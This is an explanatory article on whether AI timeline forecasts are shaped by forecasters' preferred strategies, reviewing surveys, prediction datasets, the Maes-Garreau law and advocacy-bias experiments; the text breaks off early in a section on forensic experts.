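# Motivated Forecasting of AI Timelines: When a Forecast Supports the Forecaster's Strategy

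## Timeline claims and the strategies they support

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. Executives, academics, campaigners and government advisers publish such forecasts, and many of them also recommend a course of action, such as pausing the largest systems, building faster than a rival country, investing, or passing no new laws. The forecast often makes the recommendation look better than a different forecast would.

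When a forecast supports the forecaster's strategy, people tend to suspect motivated forecasting, meaning that the wish for that strategy has shaped the date. Critics accuse AI companies of predicting that AGI will arrive soon to attract investors, and accuse sceptics of predicting that it is far off so that nobody has to worry about it. They may be right in a given case, but honest people's forecasts also agree with their strategies, since someone who expects AGI in three years will want different policies from someone who expects it in forty.

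### What a timeline claim contains

A complete timeline claim includes a milestone, a definition exact enough for two people to agree on whether the milestone has arrived, a probability, the date the forecaster made the claim, and the audience. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes close to including all five. The group, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With this definition, even readers who think the forecast is badly wrong know what event to look for. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the even-odds date at mid-2028, three months after putting it at late 2029.

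Expert timelines can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly the same, so an advocate could cite either date as the expert view on human-level AI.

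A forecaster can also choose which year to name. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has an even chance of having arrived. The mode, or most likely year, is the single year with the highest probability. An "as early as" date is the earliest the forecaster considers plausible, often with no probability attached. For AI, these dates differ because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could take many decades, and that long tail pulls the median later than the mode.

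*Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research organisation Forethought, examines Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The same forecast could therefore be described as "as early as 2027", "most likely 2028", "around 2030" or "a one in ten chance that it takes more than 25 years". Most readers would not expect the last description from a leading figure in the short-timelines camp.

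In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind "AI 2027" had pushed back their date. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old most likely year with a new model's output at the median settings of a different forecaster, Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over nine months, so part of the reported delay was real, but the rest came from comparing two different statistics.

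Ord thinks much of the public disagreement has the same source. AI enthusiasts and people afraid of AI both talk about the next few years, because an early arrival would matter so much. More cautious commentators say that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own probability distribution. A forecaster can therefore support a strategy without lying or changing their beliefs, by choosing which true number to quote. Readers can guard against this by asking for the probabilities at several dates. Listeners can be selective too, and Ord expects some government ministers to hear "the experts are unsure" and settle on whichever timeline suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

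### Four explanations for the agreement

Someone who says AGI will probably arrive by 2029 and campaigns for emergency controls could have come to hold those positions in at least four ways.

A timeline may support a strategy because it led to that strategy. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to AGI. According to the charity's *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it did so because its staff had come to think AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. But the charity had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and many staff already put it first, so the new timeline can explain the timing and degree of the shift better than its direction.

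In motivated reasoning, a person who wants a conclusion weighs the evidence in its favour without intending to deceive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described something close to this in his own past. For years he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he felt good about his research while "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the 2023 open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that people brush aside thoughts of these risks because it hurts to think their work may be destructive. His account does not prove that he believed in a long timeline because it was comfortable, since that was also the ordinary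 view in his field and he changed his mind because of how new systems performed. Bengio adds that biases probably still affect his thinking.

Strategic misstatement means stating a forecast one does not believe in order to influence others. It is the charge people make most readily, but they can seldom prove it. One example concerns Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme begun in 1982 to build intelligent computers. The project alarmed the United States, where companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. When the Japanese effort fizzled out in 1992, The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists were saying in private that colleagues had perhaps overstated its scope and threat to win government money for computer science. The accusation was anonymous and hedged, and it concerned the size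 of a rival's programme more than a forecast date. Stronger evidence would require a record of what the accused privately believed.

Forecasts can match forecasters' strategies through selection alone, without anyone's strategy biasing their beliefs. People who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them go into AGI research. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, examined predictions made well before today's language models. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median of other AI researchers. AI Impacts could not rule out that the AGI researchers simply knew more, and it treated the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. It also noted that sorting people into groups by optimism biases the overall set of predictions only if some groups speak more than others.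 Of the collected statements made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and only 12 from everyone else, including futurists.

Published predictions also skew early because people who expect AI later are less likely to mention it. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will include it and the others will leave it out. Anyone who later collects their predictions will find only the early ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, which gives this example, compared public statements with surveys and found that the predictions in public statements were earlier by less than a decade, on a very rough estimate.

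In 2021, when Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, he tried to correct for selection with a rule of thumb that people in AI and AI safety lean toward short timelines or enter the field because they hold them. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035. Most of that shift followed faster progress than he had expected, but he told the AI Futures Project's readers that the latest change, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from them or just absorbed the opinion around him.

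Of the four explanations, only motivated reasoning and misstatement are faults in the forecaster. If the forecaster settled on the timeline first and chose a strategy to fit it, a reader who discounts the timeline for being convenient loses good information. Selection is no individual forecaster's fault, but it misleads anyone who counts how many forecasters hold each view, and correcting for it requires a more representative sample of forecasters.

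The explanations also imply different responses to new evidence. Someone whose strategy rests on a timeline should change the strategy if the timeline fails. A reader posting as untanglerfish made this point to 80,000 Hours and asked the charity to commit in advance to returning to its broader mission if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity had already written that it planned to identify signs that its direction was wrong, but it had not named any figures. Without them, an outsider has a hard time telling whether the plan still depends on the timeline.

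### Recording the claim, the strategy and the direction

The first step in assessing a possibly motivated forecast is to write down three things before judging any of them: the claim with its five parts, the strategy the forecaster favours, and whether an earlier or later date would help that strategy.

Before 2023, Bengio forecast that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. A later date supported his strategy at the time, which was to carry on with the research. In August 2023, he wrote on a public blog that he had 90% confidence in a range of 5 to 20 years. By then he favored more caution about the most powerful systems, and an earlier date supported that strategy. If agreement between forecast and strategy were proof of bias, Bengio would have been biased toward later dates in the first case and earlier dates in the second.

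The table gives the usual direction for five common strategies, and the circumstances in which the opposite timeline would serve as well.

| Strategy | Timeline that usually helps | Why it helps | How the other timeline can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause frontier AI | Short | The danger is close, so ordinary lawmaking is too slow | A long timeline leaves room to negotiate and enforce a treaty |
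| Race with a rival state | Short | Today's lead could decide the outcome | A long timeline gives the rival time to catch up, which is a case for building more industry now |
| Raise capital | Short, but late enough for the money to be of use | Investors expect returns soon and fear missing out | A long timeline suits patient investors and firms selling narrower products |
| Fund long-term research | Long | New fields, doctorates and institutions have time to pay off | A short timeline makes funders readier to give anything at all |
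| Leave AI unregulated | Long | The danger is remote, so rules are premature | A short timeline makes delay look costly if a rival will not wait |

Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can favor opposite strategies. One may want to halt development because nobody knows how to control such a system, while the other wants to speed it up because a rival government might build it first. A reader can therefore infer little about a forecaster's preferred strategy from the date alone. A fairly long timeline can also accompany support for a restrictive policy. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that transformative AI is likely a decade away and that a ban on superintelligence is possible.

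80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders who forecast AGI within two to five years are "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and want to raise funding. Their forecasts may therefore reflect both selection and financial interest. It also cautions against dismissing the forecasts, because these leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else does and had been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic.

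Some campaigners for an indefinite pause on frontier models say that the date does not matter to them. They argue that AI is already dangerous enough, that the demand makes sense whether progress is fast or slow, and that a strategy upset by every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. If their strategy favors no particular date, they have less reason to shade their forecasts. But how the campaign recruits should also be checked, because a pause may be equally wise at any date and still be much easier to win support for at an early one. At least one campaigner who makes the argument grants that a good timeline is useful for outreach.

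### Which timelines to act on

Direction is also hard to settle because people may plan for a date other than the one they think most likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes a scenario's probability from its "leverage", the good that a given effort would do if that scenario happened. The note, which Forethought labels rough, compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

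People who focus on the early scenario have reasons that do not depend on how likely it is. Few others are preparing for it, AI systems are more likely to seize control when events move fast, and there will be time to switch if the early scenario does not happen. Forethought accepts that the early scenario is neglected and riskier, but thinks this argument overlooks that money, researchers and understanding grow over time, and that some work, such as building a safety community in China, cannot wait until the last two years.

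To compare the scenarios the note uses two products:

- takeover impact = reduction in the probability of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × probability of no takeover

Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition raises the risk that a handful of people end up with most of the power. It estimates that such a future is worth 55 to 90% more in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian states would probably have more influence by the later date. These estimates depend on political judgements, and a reader who rejects those judgements will get a different answer. If the 50% figure is right, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut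 it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one then has to double the leverage bar again, to three points in 2027 against one in 2035. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once clear the leverage bar and should favour short timelines. Funders probably do not clear it, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. Forethought thinks efforts to reduce takeover risk have the most leverage on timelines somewhere between two and ten years, with direct work toward the near end and money toward the far end. Efforts to improve the future in other ways do best on timelines of ten years or more.

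Ord reaches a compatible view by considering personal planning. In Forethought's essay, his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A book takes around five years to have its effect, so he now thinks he gave too much weight to the worry that he had no time to write another. He also suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than only hedging against it.

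A person's choice of work is therefore weak evidence of their timeline. A safety researcher may spend every day preparing for 2028 while believing that 2040 is more likely. This seems contradictory or dishonest only if one assumes that people should prepare for their median forecast.

### The dispute over "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known accusation of motivated forecasting is Jessica Taylor's 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam", which argued that social and financial pressures push AI forecasts toward early dates. Optimistic projects get funded. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and it went on to receive 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Fear of a rival also brings in money, as the Fifth Generation episode suggests. Taylor also pointed to how the field treats its critics. When the psychologist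 Gary Marcus listed the limits of deep learning, prominent researchers answered that he offered no alternative. Taylor thought that requiring critics to offer one would leave the public hearing only from people with a plan for building AGI. Despite the post's title, Taylor attributed most of the distortion to motivated reasoning and did not claim that most forecasters were consciously lying.

The sharpest reply in the comments was that someone could write an equally compelling essay to prove a bias toward long timelines. Other commenters suggested reasons for such a bias. They said that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding feared another if the hype faded, so it was respectable to say that AGI was far away. A researcher who said that AGI was remote but narrow AI would change every industry could also claim to be doing important work and get grants, without having to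 think about catastrophe.

Taylor answered that no equally strong essay could be written honestly, that courts don't require prosecutors to argue the other side, and that finding a pressure in one direction doesn't remove a pressure in the other. The last point is right, since opposite pressures can both exist and one can be much stronger. But Taylor's examples could not show which was stronger, because they came from a search for only one kind of pressure, so on the evidence in the post the commenter had the better argument.

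The reply rests on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that AGI will come soon, and the observation is that somebody can tell a plausible story about why forecasters would want to say "soon". Such a story would be equally available whether AGI were near or far off, because investors and rival governments exist in both cases. The ratio is therefore one, and the observation should not change anyone's forecast. The same is true of a story about why forecasters would want to say "late", so neither story is evidence about when AGI will come.

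Motives still matter under this rule. If a reader can show that a particular speaker gains from an early date, loses from a late one and would have said "soon" whatever the evidence, that speaker's forecast carries little information. The right response is to return to one's earlier estimate rather than move to a later date, since a salesman's praise for a car is not evidence that the car is bad. People can also measure whether the pressures on a whole field push mostly in one direction. The commenter who pressed Taylor hardest suggested starting with a survey of AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

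## How often AI forecasters' timelines agree with their strategies

No study seems to have measured how often AI forecasters' timelines support the strategies they argue for. Measuring this would require choosing forecasters without regard to their opinions and asking each for an expected date and a favoured policy. Someone who had not seen the dates would then judge whether an early or a late date supported each policy. Most surveys so far have covered only dates or only policies, and little has been published on how the answers were related in the few that covered both.

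Most of the available evidence compares people by occupation. These comparisons can show whether people with different jobs expect different dates, but not which strategy each person favors.

A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues came a little closer to comparing timelines with strategies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey found in 2025 that researchers' views on AI safety and governance were correlated with their views on whether human-level AI is inevitable. But a person can think human-level AI is inevitable and still a century away, so this survey didn't measure timelines either. Its response rate was also only 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its own, rival survey.

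### Wanting AGI late and expecting it soon

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers gave that statement an average of 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. Someone who suspected motivated forecasting would have predicted the safety researchers' low score, since their work looks more valuable if AGI is near.

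There were very few safety researchers, however. Field puts their share at 9%, which would be ten of 111 people, but the percentages and averages in the paper fit a smaller group of about 57 academics, 14 people in industry and seven or eight safety researchers. Answers to this statement had a standard deviation of 1.31, so an average over seven people has a standard error of about half a point. The 1.3-point gap between safety researchers and academics is probably real, but its true size could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

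Most of these safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. People who think AGI is too remote to matter seldom apply for a fellowship in AI safety, so selection alone could produce the low score. The researchers' knowledge of AI safety could also produce it. Field found that people who knew less about safety concepts tended to worry less, though the correlations were weak, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

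The statement also mixes a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 could agree or disagree with it. Another statement, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, is closer to a pure forecast. Safety researchers gave it an average score of 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. If commercial interest made people optimistic about the technology, the industry group should have scored higher than the academics, but it scored slightly lower. The industry group was 14 engineers and researchers, though, and they have less to gain from optimism than an executive raising money.

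Field's other main question asked when we *should* build AGI, with four options: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. The paper calls the results "desired AGI timelines", which are easy to misread as forecasts. The answers varied with views on risk. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

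This correlation is between a strategy and the reasons for it, and doesn't involve when people expect AGI to arrive. In Field's data, safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", yet they were the group least willing to call it far away. A reader who mistook the desired dates for forecasts would conclude that safety researchers have long timelines, when they probably have short ones.

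### Forecasts from different professions

The best source on expected dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts' answers to match the wider group they meant to sample. They also tied part of the pay to accuracy, partly because people may use a survey to express what they want instead of what they believe.

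The forecasts showed no systematic differences between the four professions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. The forecasts did not match economists' reputation for doubting AI or industry professionals' reputation for believing in it.

This is some evidence against a strong effect of professional interest. If working in AI shifted people's dates by decades, the industry group should have stood out. But only 20 of the 76 people in that group worked for one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP provides little evidence about employees of the companies with the most at stake. People in the same profession can also have opposing interests. The policy group included people from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, and from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is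 far friendlier to the technology. If both sides biased their forecasts to support their own positions, the biases could cancel out in the group's median.

About half of the total variation in the expert panelists' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half came from each person's own uncertainty. Occupation explained little of the disagreement, so it would have been useful to know each panelist's preferred policy and check whether that explained more.

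The large gap was between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues summarise the company leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while most of the panel expected it later. On average, the experts thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", the scenario closest to the leaders' claims. (The institute adopted this wording after a critic of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected to its calling the figure a 23% chance.)

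The leaders' dates suit companies that need investors, but the gap between their dates and the broader panel's doesn't show which group is biased. The comparison sets a handful of people who chose to speak in public against a few hundred who answered a questionnaire. The leaders did not all agree, and in August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. The leaders may also have known more, since they see new systems first.

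Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that its panel made between April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

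Both years assume that AGI arrives this century, and newspapers tend to leave out such conditions. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives a 40% chance by 2050. Multiplying medians this way is rough, but it suggests that, without the condition, the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s.

The superforecasters are a useful comparison because they qualified for the panel through accuracy on other subjects, mostly geopolitics, and few of them are likely to have a career or campaign that depends on AI. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than the experts did, and by spring 2026 their AGI date was three years earlier. If professional interests bias the experts' median, the bias is either small or also present among the superforecasters, who have little reason for it.

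### Safety leaders and AI researchers

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk (risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) answered a similar question shortly before attending an invitation-only summit on the subject. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

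That is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Differences in definition affect the gap, though it's hard to say in which direction. The summit's definition includes physical work, which several respondents said pushed their dates later, while LEAP's requires performance matching the top tenth of professionals. As a group, the safety leaders hold timelines that agree with their strategy, since an early date makes work on AI risk look urgent. But someone who thought AGI was a century away would probably not have become a leader in the field or been invited to the summit.

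A critic complained more strongly that the organisers had invited people close to one cluster of opinion, given them memos by its central figures and then reported that leaders agree. The organisers replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered the questions before reading them. The dispute was mainly about the questions on priorities, but the criticism of the invitations also applies to the forecast dates.

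The summit survey is still the closest to the missing study, because the same people gave a date for AGI and said where more effort should go. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those with later dates leaned substantially toward putting fewer resources into it. Earlier dates also went with higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only -0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Timelines and strategies therefore agreed to some extent even among people who move in the same circles. Honest forecasters would show the same pattern, because there is more reason to shift resources toward a danger that may arrive in six years than toward one that may arrive in twenty.

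AI Impacts' surveys reach a much wider group. Its October 2023 survey, which gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, is still the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its dates are therefore old, and such estimates can change by more than a decade in a year, since the previous survey, in 2022, gave 2060 for the same milestone.

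The 2023 survey is more useful for checking whether people with an agenda are overrepresented in a sample. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 15% responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not tell that the survey would ask about extinction. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, so campaigners on AI risk did not produce that figure.

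The check concerns risk, and a sample that is representative on risk could still be biased on dates. The only clear evidence of such bias is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. A complete sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

| Group | When asked | What they forecast | Median year |
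|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

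The safety leaders are the outliers in the table, which could reflect bias or better information. Short-term results so far do not settle which. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### A database of 95 predictions

Older evidence comes from predictions that people volunteered in books, articles and talks. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 of these predictions, going back to the 1950s. The predictions came from a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

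The paper became known for comparing experts with non-experts. Of the 62 predictions it classified as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 it classified as non-expert. The two distributions looked almost identical. One possible explanation the paper mentions is that predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient, because predictors get credit for working on something relevant and can't be proven wrong during their current careers. If experts and journalists both chose similar dates for this reason, expertise would seem to add nothing.

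But the comparison came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts noticed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the date. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries, along with "causal model" and "philosophical argument", and exactly 62 predictions had that entry. The public file did not record who was an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were counted as experts for one prediction and as non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

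Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. AGI researchers gave the convenient distance of 10 to 25 years in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the "everyone else" group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% among AGI researchers. These percentages come from small groups.

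AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey results from the data, which left 65 predictions. The two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers comes from this version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, where the median prediction since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median for people outside AI and futurism is 2101, but there were only six of them. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic AGI researchers predicted AI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic other AI researchers, while the gap at the pessimistic end was at least sixty years.

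Selection would produce a lopsided gap like this. Both fields contain people who expect AI very soon, but someone who expects it in the next century has little reason to go into AGI research, so late forecasts are missing from that field. If enthusiasm or self-interest had moved everyone's forecasts earlier by a similar amount, the gap should have been more even. Other explanations are still possible. AGI researchers who once gave late dates may have learned something that changed their minds, or may have grown more hopeful after choosing the work.

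Public statements tend to give earlier dates than surveys, but AI Impacts did not find this in every group. AI researchers in one set of interviews gave a median date of 2062, eleven years later than AI researchers who had made public statements. AGI researchers in the same interviews gave a median date two years earlier than AGI researchers who had made public statements.

### The Maes-Garreau law

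Forecasters may have interests besides income and reputation. Some people hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save them from dying, and this hope may bias their forecasts. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine on the blog The Technium, proposes as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

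Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law after the journalist Joel Garreau and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible at about the time they turned 70. She presented the idea in a 1993 talk but did not keep the data. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. He found that half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone would live to 100.

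This version of the law is too easy to satisfy. A 40-year-old who expects AI in thirty years will probably live to see it, but may have based that date on trends in computing. Even so, only 31 of the 65 predictions with usable ages in the MIRI database put AI before the predictor's death, assuming everyone lives to 80.

A better test is whether predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life, as Maes had described. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about nine (one in six) would have fallen in that window by chance. The excess of about three is only a slight cluster. The spreadsheet error does not affect this test, because the test does not use the expert labels.

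Forecasters' ages give another way to check. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be -1. In AI Impacts' version of the data, it is -0.017, practically zero.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI timelines. It adds that the law may still hold for other technologies. Copying a mind into a computer might save someone from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not, so Maes could have been right about the people in her sample. The test also covers only the wish to live forever, not other motives such as wanting a grant.

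AI Impacts suggested another test: whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Among the safety leaders in 2026, those with the earliest dates were the most worried, so they were not predicting what they hoped for. But people who work to prevent a catastrophe could have a motive to think it is close. A correlation in either direction could therefore be attributed to bias, since this motive predicts early dates among the worried as well as wishful thinking predicts them among the hopeful.

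### What 70% agreement could mean

Suppose a researcher did carry out the missing study and got the following invented results for 100 forecasters.

| | Favours a strategy that a short timeline helps | Favours a strategy that a long timeline helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | 35 | 15 |
| **Long timeline** | 15 | 35 |

Timeline and strategy agree for 35 + 35 = 70 of the forecasters. Half of them have short timelines and half favour strategies that a short timeline helps, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, 50 would agree by luck. The correlation for a table of this kind is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

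(35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4

The percentage of people whose timelines agree with their strategies means little without the totals for each timeline and strategy. If 80 of the 100 people at a gathering have short timelines and 80 favour strategies that a short timeline supports, about 68 would agree by chance. If 70 agreed, 65 people would have both a short timeline and such a strategy, 15 would have only the timeline, 15 only the strategy, and 5 neither. The correlation would be only 0.06. A critic who reported that 70% of this group held convenient timelines would mostly be describing the makeup of the group.

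Even a correlation of 0.4 doesn't show what caused the agreement. It could arise without bias if people settled on their timelines first. Suppose fifty people concluded that AGI was near and fifty that it was far off, and 35 in each group then chose the strategy that their timeline supports. The other 15 in each group had different values or thought that the opposite strategy would work better.

Motivated reasoning can produce the same table from a different starting point. Suppose strategies and timelines were unrelated at first, with 25 people in each cell, so that 50 people expected a date that was awkward for their strategy. Over the years, ten people from each awkward cell gave more and more weight to the evidence they liked and ended up sincerely believing the convenient date. That leaves 15 people in each awkward cell and 35 in each of the others.

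The arithmetic is the same for strategic misstatement, except that the 20 people don't change their minds. They only tell the researcher a date that supports their strategy, while still believing one that doesn't.

Selection can make published timelines and strategies agree even if nobody changes or misstates a belief. Suppose 200 people have thought about AI, with 50 in each of the four combinations of timeline and strategy, so that the two are unrelated. People whose timeline supports their strategy have a simpler case to explain, so 70% of them write essays and give interviews. Only 30% of the others do, perhaps because "AGI is decades away and we should pause now" is harder to argue persuasively. A researcher who looks for published forecasts would then find 35 people in each combination that agrees and 15 in each that doesn't.

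Surveying more forecasters in the same way would not distinguish between these histories, because they all produce the same four numbers. A researcher would need to know what people believed before they adopted a strategy, what they say in private, or what people who never published think. The researcher could also run an experiment, randomly assigning people a side and then asking them for an estimate.

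## What taking a side does to a person's estimates

Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have run many experiments that assign people a side at random and then ask them for an estimate. The subject is usually a court case or a debating motion rather than AI. These experiments measure advocacy bias, the shift in a person's estimates caused by having a side to argue.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of 200 people. Those who get heads must argue for a pause in AI development, those who get tails must argue against one, and everyone then forecasts the year AGI will arrive. Because the sides are assigned at random, the two groups should have nearly the same average forecast before the toss. Nobody chose a side because of a timeline, so a later difference can't come from sound inference, or from selection unless many people drop out. If the average forecast is 2035 in the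 pause group and 2040 in the other, the five-year difference is, apart from chance, an effect of the assigned side.

This works even though nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that nobody can call a single prediction biased while the truth is unknown. But if two randomly assigned groups give systematically different answers, at least one group must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, or whether both are. In the example, each group might be two and a half years off, or one might be right and the other five years off.

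Randomly assigning people to sides doesn't separate motivated reasoning from strategic misstatement, since they might also slant their estimates on purpose. Anonymous questionnaires and payment for accuracy make deliberate slanting less likely.

### Forensic experts, bargainers and law students

Psychologists who testify for opposite sides in court tend to give risk scores that help the side that hired them, even when they assess the same offender with the same test. This could be entirely due to how lawyers choose their experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for psychologists who are likely to support their case.

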